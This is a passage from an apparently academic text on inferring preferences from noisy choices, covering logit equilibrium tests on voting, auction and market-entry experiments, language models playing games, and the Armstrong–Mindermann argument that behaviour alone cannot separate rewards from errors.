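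The data from Jack Ochs's matching pennies experiment, discussed earlier, are enough for a small version of the test. Count Column's prize as 1. Row's smaller prize was then 0.25 and the larger one was 1. Suppose the observer knows everything except the larger prize, R, and assumes that both players are logit agents with the same precision. Row played Up 52.7 per cent of the time, which made Left worse than Right for Column by 0.054. Column played Left 36.6 per cent of the time, which implies a precision of 10.2. Row's log-odds of Up over Down were 0.108, so

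10.2 × (0.366R − 0.634 × 0.25) = 0.108.

The solution is R = 0.46, less than half the true prize. Even lowering the precision to λ = 2 raises the estimate only to 0.58. As we saw, the same data fit the true prize if Row is risk averse or is about twenty times less precise than Column, but an observer who didn't know the prize would see no sign that the estimate was wrong.

### Why people vote

Merlo and Palfrey ran the test on 1,500 elections that Levine and Palfrey had held in a laboratory at UCLA. Each group had 9, 27 or 51 people in two parties of unequal size. Everyone in the winning party received 1, everyone in the losing party received nothing, and everyone received 0.5 in a tie. In each election, each person privately drew a cost of voting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.55, and then voted or abstained. Turnout was 44 per cent in the smallest groups and 33 per cent in the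 largest.

Merlo and Palfrey withheld the individual costs from the estimator. They gave it the fact that costs were spread evenly between zero and an upper limit, and used it to estimate that limit along with the precision λ. They ran the estimation four times, each time with a different theory of why people vote.

In the instrumental theory, people care only about their own payment. A vote matters only when it turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth 0.5. If p is the chance of being decisive in this way, a person with cost c votes with probability

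1 / (1 + exp(λ(c − p/2))).

The chance p depends on how likely everyone else is to vote, so the solution is a logit equilibrium. The altruistic theory adds a concern for the payments of others in the same party. The expressive theory adds a fixed pleasure from voting. In the ethical theory, each person follows the rule that would be best for the party if every member followed it.

| Theory | Inferred upper limit of costs (true value 0.55) | Standard error | Voucher needed |
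|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Altruistic | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Expressive | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Ethical | 5.90 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

The last column gives the payment to each voter that would raise turnout by ten percentage points, from 37 to 47 per cent.

The ethical theory's estimate of the limit was more than ten times too high. People who voted for the good of their party would turn out in large numbers, so the theory can explain a turnout of 37 per cent only if voting is very expensive. Its voucher of 1.43 would have brought nearly everyone to the polls, because nobody's real cost was above 0.55. Yet all four theories matched average turnout to within two percentage points at every group size. The ethical theory fit the full record worse, with a log-likelihood 18.5 below that of the instrumental theory, which has the same number of parameters.

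All four versions used logit noise, so the assumed objective made the difference. The comparison is most direct among the first three, because in the ethical version the noise affects which rule a person follows rather than the decision to vote.

The expressive theory shows how an inferred reward can be inaccurate and still useful. Under this theory, the average cost of voting is estimated at 0.42 and the pleasure of voting at 0.13, for a net cost of 0.29. The instrumental theory includes no pleasure, and under it the average cost is estimated at 0.29. The record is enough to estimate the net cost quite well, but it provides little information about how that divides into a cost and a pleasure. A voucher changes only the net cost, so both theories lead to the same choice of voucher.

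This is the most encouraging result for logit equilibrium as a way of recovering rewards, but the setup made estimation much easier. Only one number was missing, the known value of winning fixed the scale, the shape of the cost distribution was given, and the different group sizes varied the chance of being decisive. Merlo and Palfrey also kept the error model the same throughout, so their results don't show whether another kind of noise would have worked as well. Nobody offered voters the voucher, so its predicted effect is untested.

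### What a bid reveals

The result for auctions was less favourable. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, used bids from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989 with eighteen business students, split into three sessions of six. Before each auction, every student learned their own valuation of the object, which was drawn uniformly from $0 to $30. The highest bidder won and received their valuation minus their bid. Each student submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six. Bajari and Hortaçsu set the valuations aside and tried to recover their distribution from the bids.

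A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. If bidders are risk neutral and strike the best balance, each bid b reveals a valuation v:

v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1) g(b)),

where N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is the density of bids at b. In equilibrium with three bidders, everyone bids two thirds of their valuation, and the formula multiplies each bid by 1.5 to recover it. The students bid more than that. If all of them bid four fifths of their valuations, which is roughly what they did, the formula would make every valuation 20 per cent too high.

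Bajari and Hortaçsu compared this model with several others. One version allowed each bidder's valuations to come from a different distribution, and another made bidders risk averse. In a learning model, bidders responded to the bids they had seen. In the logit equilibrium, bidders were risk neutral and made payoff-sensitive errors. The table gives the average gap between the true and inferred cumulative distributions of valuations, so zero would be a perfect match.

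| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, bidders alike | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Nash, bidders differ | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Nash, risk averse | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Learning | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Logit equilibrium | 0.118 | 0.105 |

Logit equilibrium did worst with six bidders and second worst with three. Its estimated valuations ran from $2.31 to $38.12 with three bidders and from $8.44 to $31.21 with six. In both cases the average estimated valuation is about $20, when it should be $15.

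With three bidders, logit equilibrium did about as badly as the basic Nash model, probably because both assume risk neutrality and so tend to treat high bids as a sign of high valuations. With six bidders, the problem is the error model itself. If the five rivals bid in equilibrium, a bid of $10 wins only about 1 per cent of the time. For someone whose valuation is $1, every bid up to several dollars then has an expected payoff of almost zero, so a logit agent picks among them nearly at random. But the students with low valuations bid close to what the object was worth to them, and no student bid more than their valuation. Because the model predicts so much scatter, using it to infer valuations from low bids yields little information.

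Logit errors should also have been larger with six bidders, because each had less to gain, but the bids were closer to equilibrium.

Noise and valuations are hard to separate here. As Bajari and Hortaçsu explain, the Nash formula can account for the bids from one kind of auction without any errors, so λ can't be identified without further information. So they assumed that valuations had the same distribution with three bidders as with six. But they report a different range for each, so it isn't clear that the estimates used this assumption.

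Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found in 2002 that logit equilibrium with risk aversion fits auction bids well. They knew the valuations and estimated only the risk aversion and the precision. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried the same combination with the valuations hidden, it fitted extremely poorly. An error model that describes behaviour well when the rewards are known can therefore still be bad at inferring them.

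The risk-averse model came closest to the truth, but it too relied on outside information. Bajari and Hortaçsu could not get sensible estimates of risk aversion from two of the three sessions, so they set it to 0.5 for everyone, a typical figure from earlier experiments. In the 2003 working paper, they therefore preferred the risk-neutral model in which bidders differ. In the abstract of the published version, *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?* (2005), they instead singled out the risk-averse model as giving reasonable estimates.

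The model with differing bidders is an odd choice because its central assumption was false, since everyone's valuations came from the same distribution. But the bidders behaved differently, and one bid so aggressively that the model overestimated that bidder's valuations by 23 per cent. Bajari and Hortaçsu suggest that this person may have enjoyed winning. If so, the higher estimate could be closer to the person's real reward than the amount the experimenters assigned.

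### Entering and leaving a market

In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) applied the test to a game played over multiple periods. Students played in pairs, each running a firm that could enter or leave a market each period. A firm alone in the market earned 2A. In the simpler version of the game, a firm that shared the market earned 2A − B. A firm that left received a random payment between 0 and 1, and a firm that entered paid C plus a random amount in the same range. Each student saw their own random amount before deciding.

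As we saw earlier, the shocks in a model of noisy choice can represent rewards that the analyst doesn't see, and here they did. The estimator used their true distribution, which was uniform, so it didn't need the logit formula. It assumed that the firms were in equilibrium and made no errors. In simulations where this was true, it recovered A, B and C accurately. The next table shows what it inferred from the students' choices.

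| True A | Inferred A | Inferred B (true value 0.60) | Inferred C (true value 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The estimates of A were in the right order, but the inferred harm from a competitor was about a third of the true figure, and the inferred entry fee was about three times the true fee.

The main cause was inertia, Salz and Vespa's term for the students' tendency to stay where they were. When A was 0.25 and both firms were in the market, a firm should have stayed 60 per cent of the time, but students stayed 77 per cent. A firm outside the market with its rival inside should have entered 40 per cent of the time, but students entered only 29 per cent. The estimator could represent this reluctance only through the rewards, so it overestimated the entry fee. Practice didn't remove the inertia. Adding a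 perceived cost of switching to the model brought the estimates of B and C closer to the truth, but someone who didn't know the real entry fee would have had little reason to call that extra cost a mistake.

Salz and Vespa had run the game at all three values of A, so they could also test how well the estimates from one version predicted what a firm would be worth in another. Predictions from the versions with A at 0.40 or 0.25 were wrong by 41 to 84 per cent on average, and those from A = 0.05 were wrong by more than 300 per cent. Scaling up the estimate to predict the largest market turns a small error, 0.08 instead of 0.05, into a large one, 0.64 instead of 0.40. At that level of profit, the model predicts that no firm would ever leave.

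In a second version of the game, firms that shared the market could also collude by restricting output, which would violate the equilibrium assumption in another way. Salz and Vespa designed the study mainly to measure how much error this caused. The error was modest because most attempts at collusion soon broke down.

### Language models as players

The four 2026 studies below fit noisy-choice models to language models that play games with stated payoffs. None of them treated the payoffs as unknown and tried to recover them, so they test the error model but not the inference of rewards. The payoffs are also "known" in a weaker sense than in the experiments with people, because they are numbers in a prompt and nobody pays the language model.

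*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives the most direct estimates of precision. In one of its games, each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. The fitted precision was 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.53 for Claude Haiku.

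*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) estimates λ for people at between 4 and 16 when rewards run from 0 to 1. Merlo and Palfrey's voters, with a λ of 4.05 when winning was worth 1, are at the bottom of that range. The figures for language models are per point in the game. If the best and worst outcomes were ten points apart, rescaling them to 1 and 0 would make those figures ten times larger. Pechon-Elkins and Chun decline to make this comparison. The reward function they used in the fit was a rough substitute for the game's real payoffs. Their results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, so λ partly reflects a choice made by whoever runs the model.

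Even with these caveats, QRE's precision parameter explained little. A model that assumed a fixed tendency to bluff, regardless of payoffs, predicted new choices at least as well as QRE. Wording could matter more than payoffs. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game in drier language, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8 to about 66 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent.

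Pechon-Elkins and Chun's results for a repeated prisoner's dilemma show how an objective can be mistaken for error. The fitted precision was zero, the value for random choice, for every model with usable data, yet these models cooperated about nine times in ten. The reward function in the fit favoured defection in most rounds. A logit agent with those rewards would cooperate at most half the time in those rounds, whatever its precision, so zero was the least bad fit. An earlier release of the paper gave another model, Kimi K2, a precision of 1.10 in this game. The researchers withdrew that figure after finding that 78 per cent of Kimi K2's recorded moves were defections that their software had filled in when the model returned an empty answer.

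Estimates of precision also depend on what the analyst assumes the player believes. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four models play 144 games with two actions per player, and fitted a logit response assuming that each model expected its opponent to choose at random. Three of the models responded to differences in expected payoff about twice as strongly as people did. The fourth, the reasoning model GPT-OSS, responded about as strongly as people, but it was not necessarily less precise than the other models. When Ferraz and colleagues let the depth of reasoning vary, they estimated that the other three models and the human players were near level 1, and GPT-OSS near level 2. A level-2 player doesn't expect its opponent to choose at random, so the first fit calculated GPT-OSS's expected payoffs from the wrong belief.

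*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) compared logit equilibrium with a more flexible alternative on 201,600 decisions by six versions of GPT-5. The alternative allows the players' actions to be correlated and sets a separate limit on how much payoff a player may lose by mistakenly choosing each action. Logit equilibrium did better on games that Zhao and colleagues constructed by pairing human with AI play, while the alternative fitted games between language models better overall. The alternative's better fit is less impressive given that, with two players and two actions each, it has four adjustable limits to explain only three free probabilities of joint play.

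The strongest evidence against logit noise in language models comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which studies six models in a version of matching pennies. Foster varied Row's prize for one of the two matches and the order of the actions in the prompt. When the prize was eight times the base amount and the models could reason before answering, they seemed to play like people, choosing Up (which Foster calls Top) 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people in an earlier experiment.

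But the variation in their choices depended little on payoffs. When both matches paid the same, Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Pooled across the two orders, it chose each action 50 per cent of the time, as an indifferent logit agent would. An observer who saw only one order would infer a strong preference for the first action. Foster also gave Gemma 4 72 prompts in which the prize was four or eight times the base amount, 40 times each, and for 65 of them it chose Up every time. An observer could learn from those replies that Up was better, but not whether the prize was four or eight times the base amount.

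## Can behaviour alone ever separate objectives from errors?

Gemma 4 habitually picked whichever action the prompt listed first. A player could do this by mistake or because it wanted to pick first-listed actions, and its record of choices would be the same either way. We call the habit an error because we assume that nobody wants to choose actions by their position in a list, and no record of choices could confirm that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same problem arises for any behaviour.

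### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns R into π. To set aside the problem of too little data, they assume the observer knows π completely and so can predict everything the agent will do.

Even this places no limit on R. If the planner p returns π whatever reward function it receives, then p(R) = π for every R, so every pair (p, R) is compatible. If a driver's planner leads to cutting in whatever the driver wants, a driver who cuts in may want to get ahead, to stay behind or to please the other drivers.

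Three "degenerate" pairs are easy to construct for any policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and drives this way anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
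| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always errs |

In earlier sections, adding a second environment or a new partner removed some ambiguities. Doing so does not necessarily separate objectives from errors, because a planner can specify a different response to every environment and every partner.

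This matters for a machine that acts on someone's behalf. Its regret is the gap between the most reward it could have earned for that person and what it earned. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for machines that see a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to rewards inferred from behaviour.

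To see why, compare a reward function R with its negative, −R. The best policy under one is the worst under the other. The machine's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more. In the lopsided matching pennies game at λ = 1, Up is better for Row than Down by 2.13, or worse by 2.13 if Row's true rewards are the negatives of those we assumed. An assistant that guards against both possibilities can do no better than choose by coin toss, which loses about 1.07 per round on average in either case. This bound is for the worst case, and an assistant with good reason to doubt the negative rewards can expect to do much better.

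*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for single decisions. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records will then choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are.

### Why good predictions are not enough

Compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so observing more of that behaviour cannot make one pair more likely relative to another. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where no observation can favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. That ambiguity is harmless because both theories give the right predictions, but ambiguity about rewards can do great harm, because a machine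 that maximises one compatible reward may act very differently from one that maximises another.

A reader's comment on that essay describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. This person may want to stop drinking coffee but lack the willpower, or may be making a mistake by avoiding heroin, since anyone who tried it would want more. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but an assistant acting on the first would help the person give up coffee, while an assistant acting on the second would supply heroin.

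Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy problem because it removes all limits on data and computation, but he still considers it wide open.

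Christiano argues that the usual standard in machine learning, that more accurate models are better, gives no guidance here. With a perfectly accurate model of a person, a machine can imitate that person but do no better. To do better, it needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which parts of their behaviour to drop. Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

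### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward function, even though that planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

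Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for π with one short added instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few instructions to build from π, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Negating both parts of a compatible pair (p, R) gives another compatible pair, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. The program for the negated pair is only slightly longer.

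The remaining step is to show that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. A reasonable pair has to specify how biased the agent is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, change how much they will pay for goods, and seem to change it more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is due to bias, whereas π contains only the prices.

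Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal and this last step a conjecture. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, where basic operations such as finding the largest number in a list are short, and they rely on intuition to decide what counts as short. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer saw little new in the regret bound and considered the simplicity argument the main contribution. The reviewer wanted the complexity assumption supported more rigorously, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

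The conjecture is open to doubt, because even a very complex reasonable pair may be part of the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If the brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for π may use them, and the degenerate pairs would then have slightly longer descriptions than the true one.

The result about negatives is harder to avoid. Which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest or the smallest number in a list, which has nothing to do with what the agent wants.

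Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair is still among the simplest if running time counts as well as length. The other two pairs also remain among the simplest if planners have access to a reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

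### Logit play and the sign of the reward

In the logit formula, behaviour depends only on the product of precision and reward. Since

(−λ) × (−r(a)) = λ r(a),

an agent that wants the opposite of what we think, and chooses worse actions more often than better ones, behaves exactly like the agent we had in mind. This is the scale ambiguity with a multiplier of −1, and the equilibrium survives for the same reason as before. It also survives in Markov games, where reversing the signs of an agent's rewards and temperature reverses the sign of every value in the soft Bellman equations and leaves every choice probability unchanged.

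When each player has separate rewards, the observer can reverse the sign for each player independently, so three drivers give eight combinations that fit equally well. In a zero-sum game, the players share one reward table, so their signs can only reverse together. Virk and colleagues prove that exactly one pair of weights and temperature fits the play, but even in this case their theorem depends on the temperature being positive. If it could be negative, reversing the signs of both the weights and the temperature would give a second solution with the same norm.

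Reversing one player's sign can also change another player's inferred motive from kindness to spite. Suppose one chef passes tomatoes to another, who cooks them. The second chef may like cooking, and the first may pass the tomatoes out of kindness. Or the second may hate cooking and do it by mistake, while the first passes the tomatoes out of malice. In a model with altruism like Villin and Dimitrakakis's, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

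All three degenerate pairs have counterparts in the logit family if we add a bias b(a) towards each action, so that P(a) is proportional to exp(λ r(a) + b(a)). Each line below reproduces Row's log-odds of 2.13 for Up over Down.

| Counterpart of | λ | Up's advantage in reward | Bias towards Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent pair | 0 | Any number | 2.13 |
| Greedy pair | 1 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy pair | −1 | −2.13 | 0 |

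The standard logit model excludes the first line by setting the bias to zero and the last by requiring λ to be positive. Both restrictions are assumed rather than inferred from the data, and as we saw, even observing play with new partners would not reveal a constant bias.

An observer who accepts these restrictions can learn about the agent's reward from its behaviour. As we saw earlier, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability can reproduce any behaviour, so without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't learn what the agent wants from that reward. But for a single logit agent with λ = 1, it differs from the true reward only by shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this reward is sufficient for comparing policies in the same environment with the same discount factor, because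 shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. In a game, this would also require the other players to keep behaving as they did.

### Assuming that better actions are more common

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be inferred from observations alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. One of the weakest is that λ is positive, which means only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Anyone who infers a wish from an action relies on a similar assumption.

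An observer can use a payment to test the sign of λ, but only with another normative assumption, that Row likes money. In the earlier example, paying Row 1 for each play of Down lowered the rate of Up from 89.4 to 75.6 per cent. If λ is −1 and Row's original rewards have the opposite sign, the same payment raises the rate to 95.8 per cent. But if Row might dislike money, a fall in the rate of Up is consistent with either sign.

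The observer can infer more by assuming more about the agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the agent has no regret in the long run, behaviour generally reveals the agent's preferred action in each state, but not how it ranks the others. Assuming logit choice gives a guarantee on the accuracy of the whole inferred reward function. But the paper notes that a perfect logit agent would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a poor description of people with limited reasoning.

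A positive λ also does not detect systematic bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. We cannot distinguish these explanations with a model that treats errors as random. The assumption failed in Melo and colleagues' experiment, where students chose Row's best action least often.

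One response is to add specific biases to the model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* combines a positive precision with four other departures from ideal choice: discounting the future, sometimes looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and occasional random choices. The researchers told three language models in writing what to value, such as their own earnings, equality or the environment, and had them play three games with scripted partners. The full model predicted new choices better than simpler versions, and a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, though the weights varied between games and between language models.

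Good predictions in new games suggest that the inferred preferences capture something stable, but they don't confirm the signs. Reversing all the rewards and making the planner minimise wherever it now maximises would give equally good predictions. The model also requires the weight on the environment to be zero or positive, so a player that wanted to harm the environment would probably appear not to care about it, and the model would count some of its deliberate choices as errors.

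Researchers who train language models on people's judgements often let λ vary instead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists methods that adjust λ for the type of feedback or the expertise of the person giving it. It argues that lowering λ for a whole scenario also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias. Moreover, when λ is lowered, a biased choice counts for less but is still treated as evidence in the wrong direction.

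### Learning the planner from known rewards

An observer could learn the planner from data instead of listing biases in advance. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Counting versions with and without logit noise, there were twelve agents.

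The researchers assumed that each agent plans in the same way on similar grids. The inferred rewards could still have the wrong sign under that assumption, so they needed a second one. In one method, the observer knows the agent's rewards on 7,000 grids and trains a neural network to predict the agent's behaviour from them. The observer then searches for the rewards that best explain the agent's behaviour on 1,000 other grids. In another method, the observer knows none of the rewards, but starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

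The table shows what percentage of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last column shows how well each method predicted the perfect planner's actions on grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward earned, all agents | Reward earned, perfect planner | Actions predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
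| Assume logit choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learn both, starting near perfect planning | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but inferred almost nothing useful about the rewards. It earned 2.6 per cent for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which agent's behaviour it was given. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect roughly this result when a method is designed only to fit behaviour well.

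Shah and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about learned planners than these averages suggest. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planning algorithm, the algorithm earned 98.1 per cent for the perfect planner, and they concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their conclusion holds for all six agents without noise, but for five of the six noisy agents the learned planner did better than the exact algorithm, which earned less than 10 per cent for two of them.

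*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards without modelling the planner. It trains a neural network on behaviour labelled with the true rewards, to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The paper proves that with enough data the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, and the method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' test. When two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the prediction depends only on how common each was in the training examples. If most of the drivers who cut in during training wanted to get ahead, the network will tend to infer the same about a driver who misjudged the gap.

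These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because someone had to supply the known rewards or the near-perfect starting point. The methods also require people to behave the same way where their rewards are known and where they aren't. The grids contained no other agents, but in a game a planner includes beliefs about the other players. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that people's precision differs even between simple games with two actions per player.

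### Evidence beyond choice

An observer can also ask people what they meant to do. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. They test whether preferences can be inferred better from people's choices and comments in their own words than from their choices alone. Participants judged the resulting profiles of themselves. Using their judgements as the standard requires another normative assumption, though a reasonable one, that people know what they want.

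People's views of their own mistakes can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Answers about values can also depend on the order of the questions. An observer who relies on such answers has to decide which ones to trust.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks people for new demonstrations instead of explanations. When a person's demonstrations seem to neglect some feature of a task, the robot asks the person to pay attention to that feature and demonstrate the task again. The method then assumes high precision for that feature in the new demonstrations and low precision for the others, with the same reward function throughout. It attributes any change in behaviour after the request to attention, so it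 would be wrong about someone who changed only to please the robot.

The way an agent is built can provide evidence that its choices don't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand in which Alice can call or fold against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob the better hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

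If Alice were a computer program, an observer could settle the question by reading her code. One version of the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But this works only if the variable named as her chance of winning represents that chance. If Alice were human, the observer would have to find the corresponding variable in her brain without any labels.

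## Which further observations help?

An observer usually can't read an agent's code, so most of the extra evidence must come from observing more of its behaviour. More data from the same game only gives more precise estimates of what can already be inferred from that game, while data from a changed game can remove an ambiguity altogether. The table assumes that agents follow the logit formula with a positive precision that stays the same when the game changes.

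| What the observer adds | What it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| New partners | How Row's reward depends on Column's action | Scale, shaping |
| Known payments | Scale | Dependence on Column's action, shaping |
| New rules for how actions change the state | Shaping | Dependence on Column's action, scale |

### A second partner

In the lopsided matching pennies game, call Row's larger prize R and the smaller one r. The observer knows that mismatches bring Row nothing, but doesn't know R, r or λ. When Column plays Left 31.3 per cent of the time, Row's log-odds of Up over Down are 2.13, so

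λ(0.313R − 0.687r) = 2.13.

Row then meets a partner who plays Left half the time, and plays Up 98.2 per cent of the time. Those log-odds are 4, so

λ(0.5R − 0.5r) = 4.

Together the equations give λR = 9 and λr = 1, so the prizes are in the ratio 9 : 1. Because of the scale ambiguity, λ itself remains unknown however many partners Row meets, but a third partner can still test the model. Against someone who plays Left 20 per cent of the time, Row's log-odds should be 1. A clear departure would mean that Row's errors are not logit or that Row misjudges its partners.

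How much a second partner helps depends on how that partner plays. The table gives the standard errors after 1,000 plays with the original Column and 1,000 with the second partner, when λ is 1.

| Second partner plays Left | Error in λr (true value 1) | Error in λR (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Never | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The first partner in the table is too similar to Column for the observer to learn anything useful. Against the second, Row makes only about 18 mistakes in 1,000 plays, so the observer has few to learn from. Against a partner who never plays Left, the larger prize is irrelevant and Row plays Up by mistake 27 per cent of the time. The observer can therefore measure λr accurately and then use the original data to work out λR.

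### A known payment

Suppose the observer now pays Row an extra 1 for each play of Up, while Column plays as before. Row's log-odds of playing Up then rise by λ. Here Row's rate of Up rises from 89.4 to 95.8 per cent, which raises the log-odds from 2.13 to 3.13. The observer concludes that λ = 1, and therefore that R = 9 and r = 1. Without the second partner, the observer could still have learned λ from the payment, but would have had only one equation for the two prizes.

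If Column can respond, it plays Left less often as Row plays Up more, and play settles where Row's log-odds are 2.90. An observer who ignored Column's response would estimate λ at 0.77. An observer who watched Column could correct this estimate, because Left has become 2.3 percentage points less frequent and, with λ(R + r) = 10, that accounts for the 0.23 missing from the estimate.

The calculation also assumes that Row values money linearly. Suppose the prizes are money and Row values an amount m at m^0.6, as in one of the estimates discussed earlier. An extra 1 is then worth 1 to Row when the prize is otherwise 0, but only 0.24 when it is otherwise 9. Averaged over Column's play, the payment is worth 0.76, so the inferred precision is 24 per cent too low. The inference is even more sensitive to a change in precision, because that affects all of the log-odds, not only the part due to the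 payment. If the payment made Row 5 per cent less precise, the log-odds would rise to 2.97 instead of 3.13, and the observer would infer a λ of 0.84.

Paying Row to play Down instead avoids this last problem. The observer can raise the payment until Row plays Up and Down equally often, which happens at 2.13. The payment then equals Up's advantage, whatever Row's precision is, even if it changed along the way. Like the switch points discussed earlier, this method works for any response rule that favours better actions, but fails if Row has a constant bias towards one action.

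### New rules and new rivals

In games that unfold over time, the observer also faces an ambiguity called shaping, in which a bonus is added for being in a state and subtracted from the actions that lead there. Cao and colleagues proved that a second environment can remove this ambiguity for a single agent. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) look for a counterpart to that theorem in games with rivals, and prove that new rules and new rivals serve different purposes.

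New rivals can't remove shaping, because under fixed rules a shaping bonus leaves Row's choices unchanged whoever the rival is.

Observing play under new rules can't make up for observing too few rivals. Suppose a game has two states, A and B, and Row may be receiving a bonus that depends only on the state and Column's action. In state A, the bonus is 4 if Column plays Left and 0 otherwise. In state B, it is 5 if Column plays Left and 1 otherwise. Row can't affect the bonus directly but might try to reach the state where it is larger on average.

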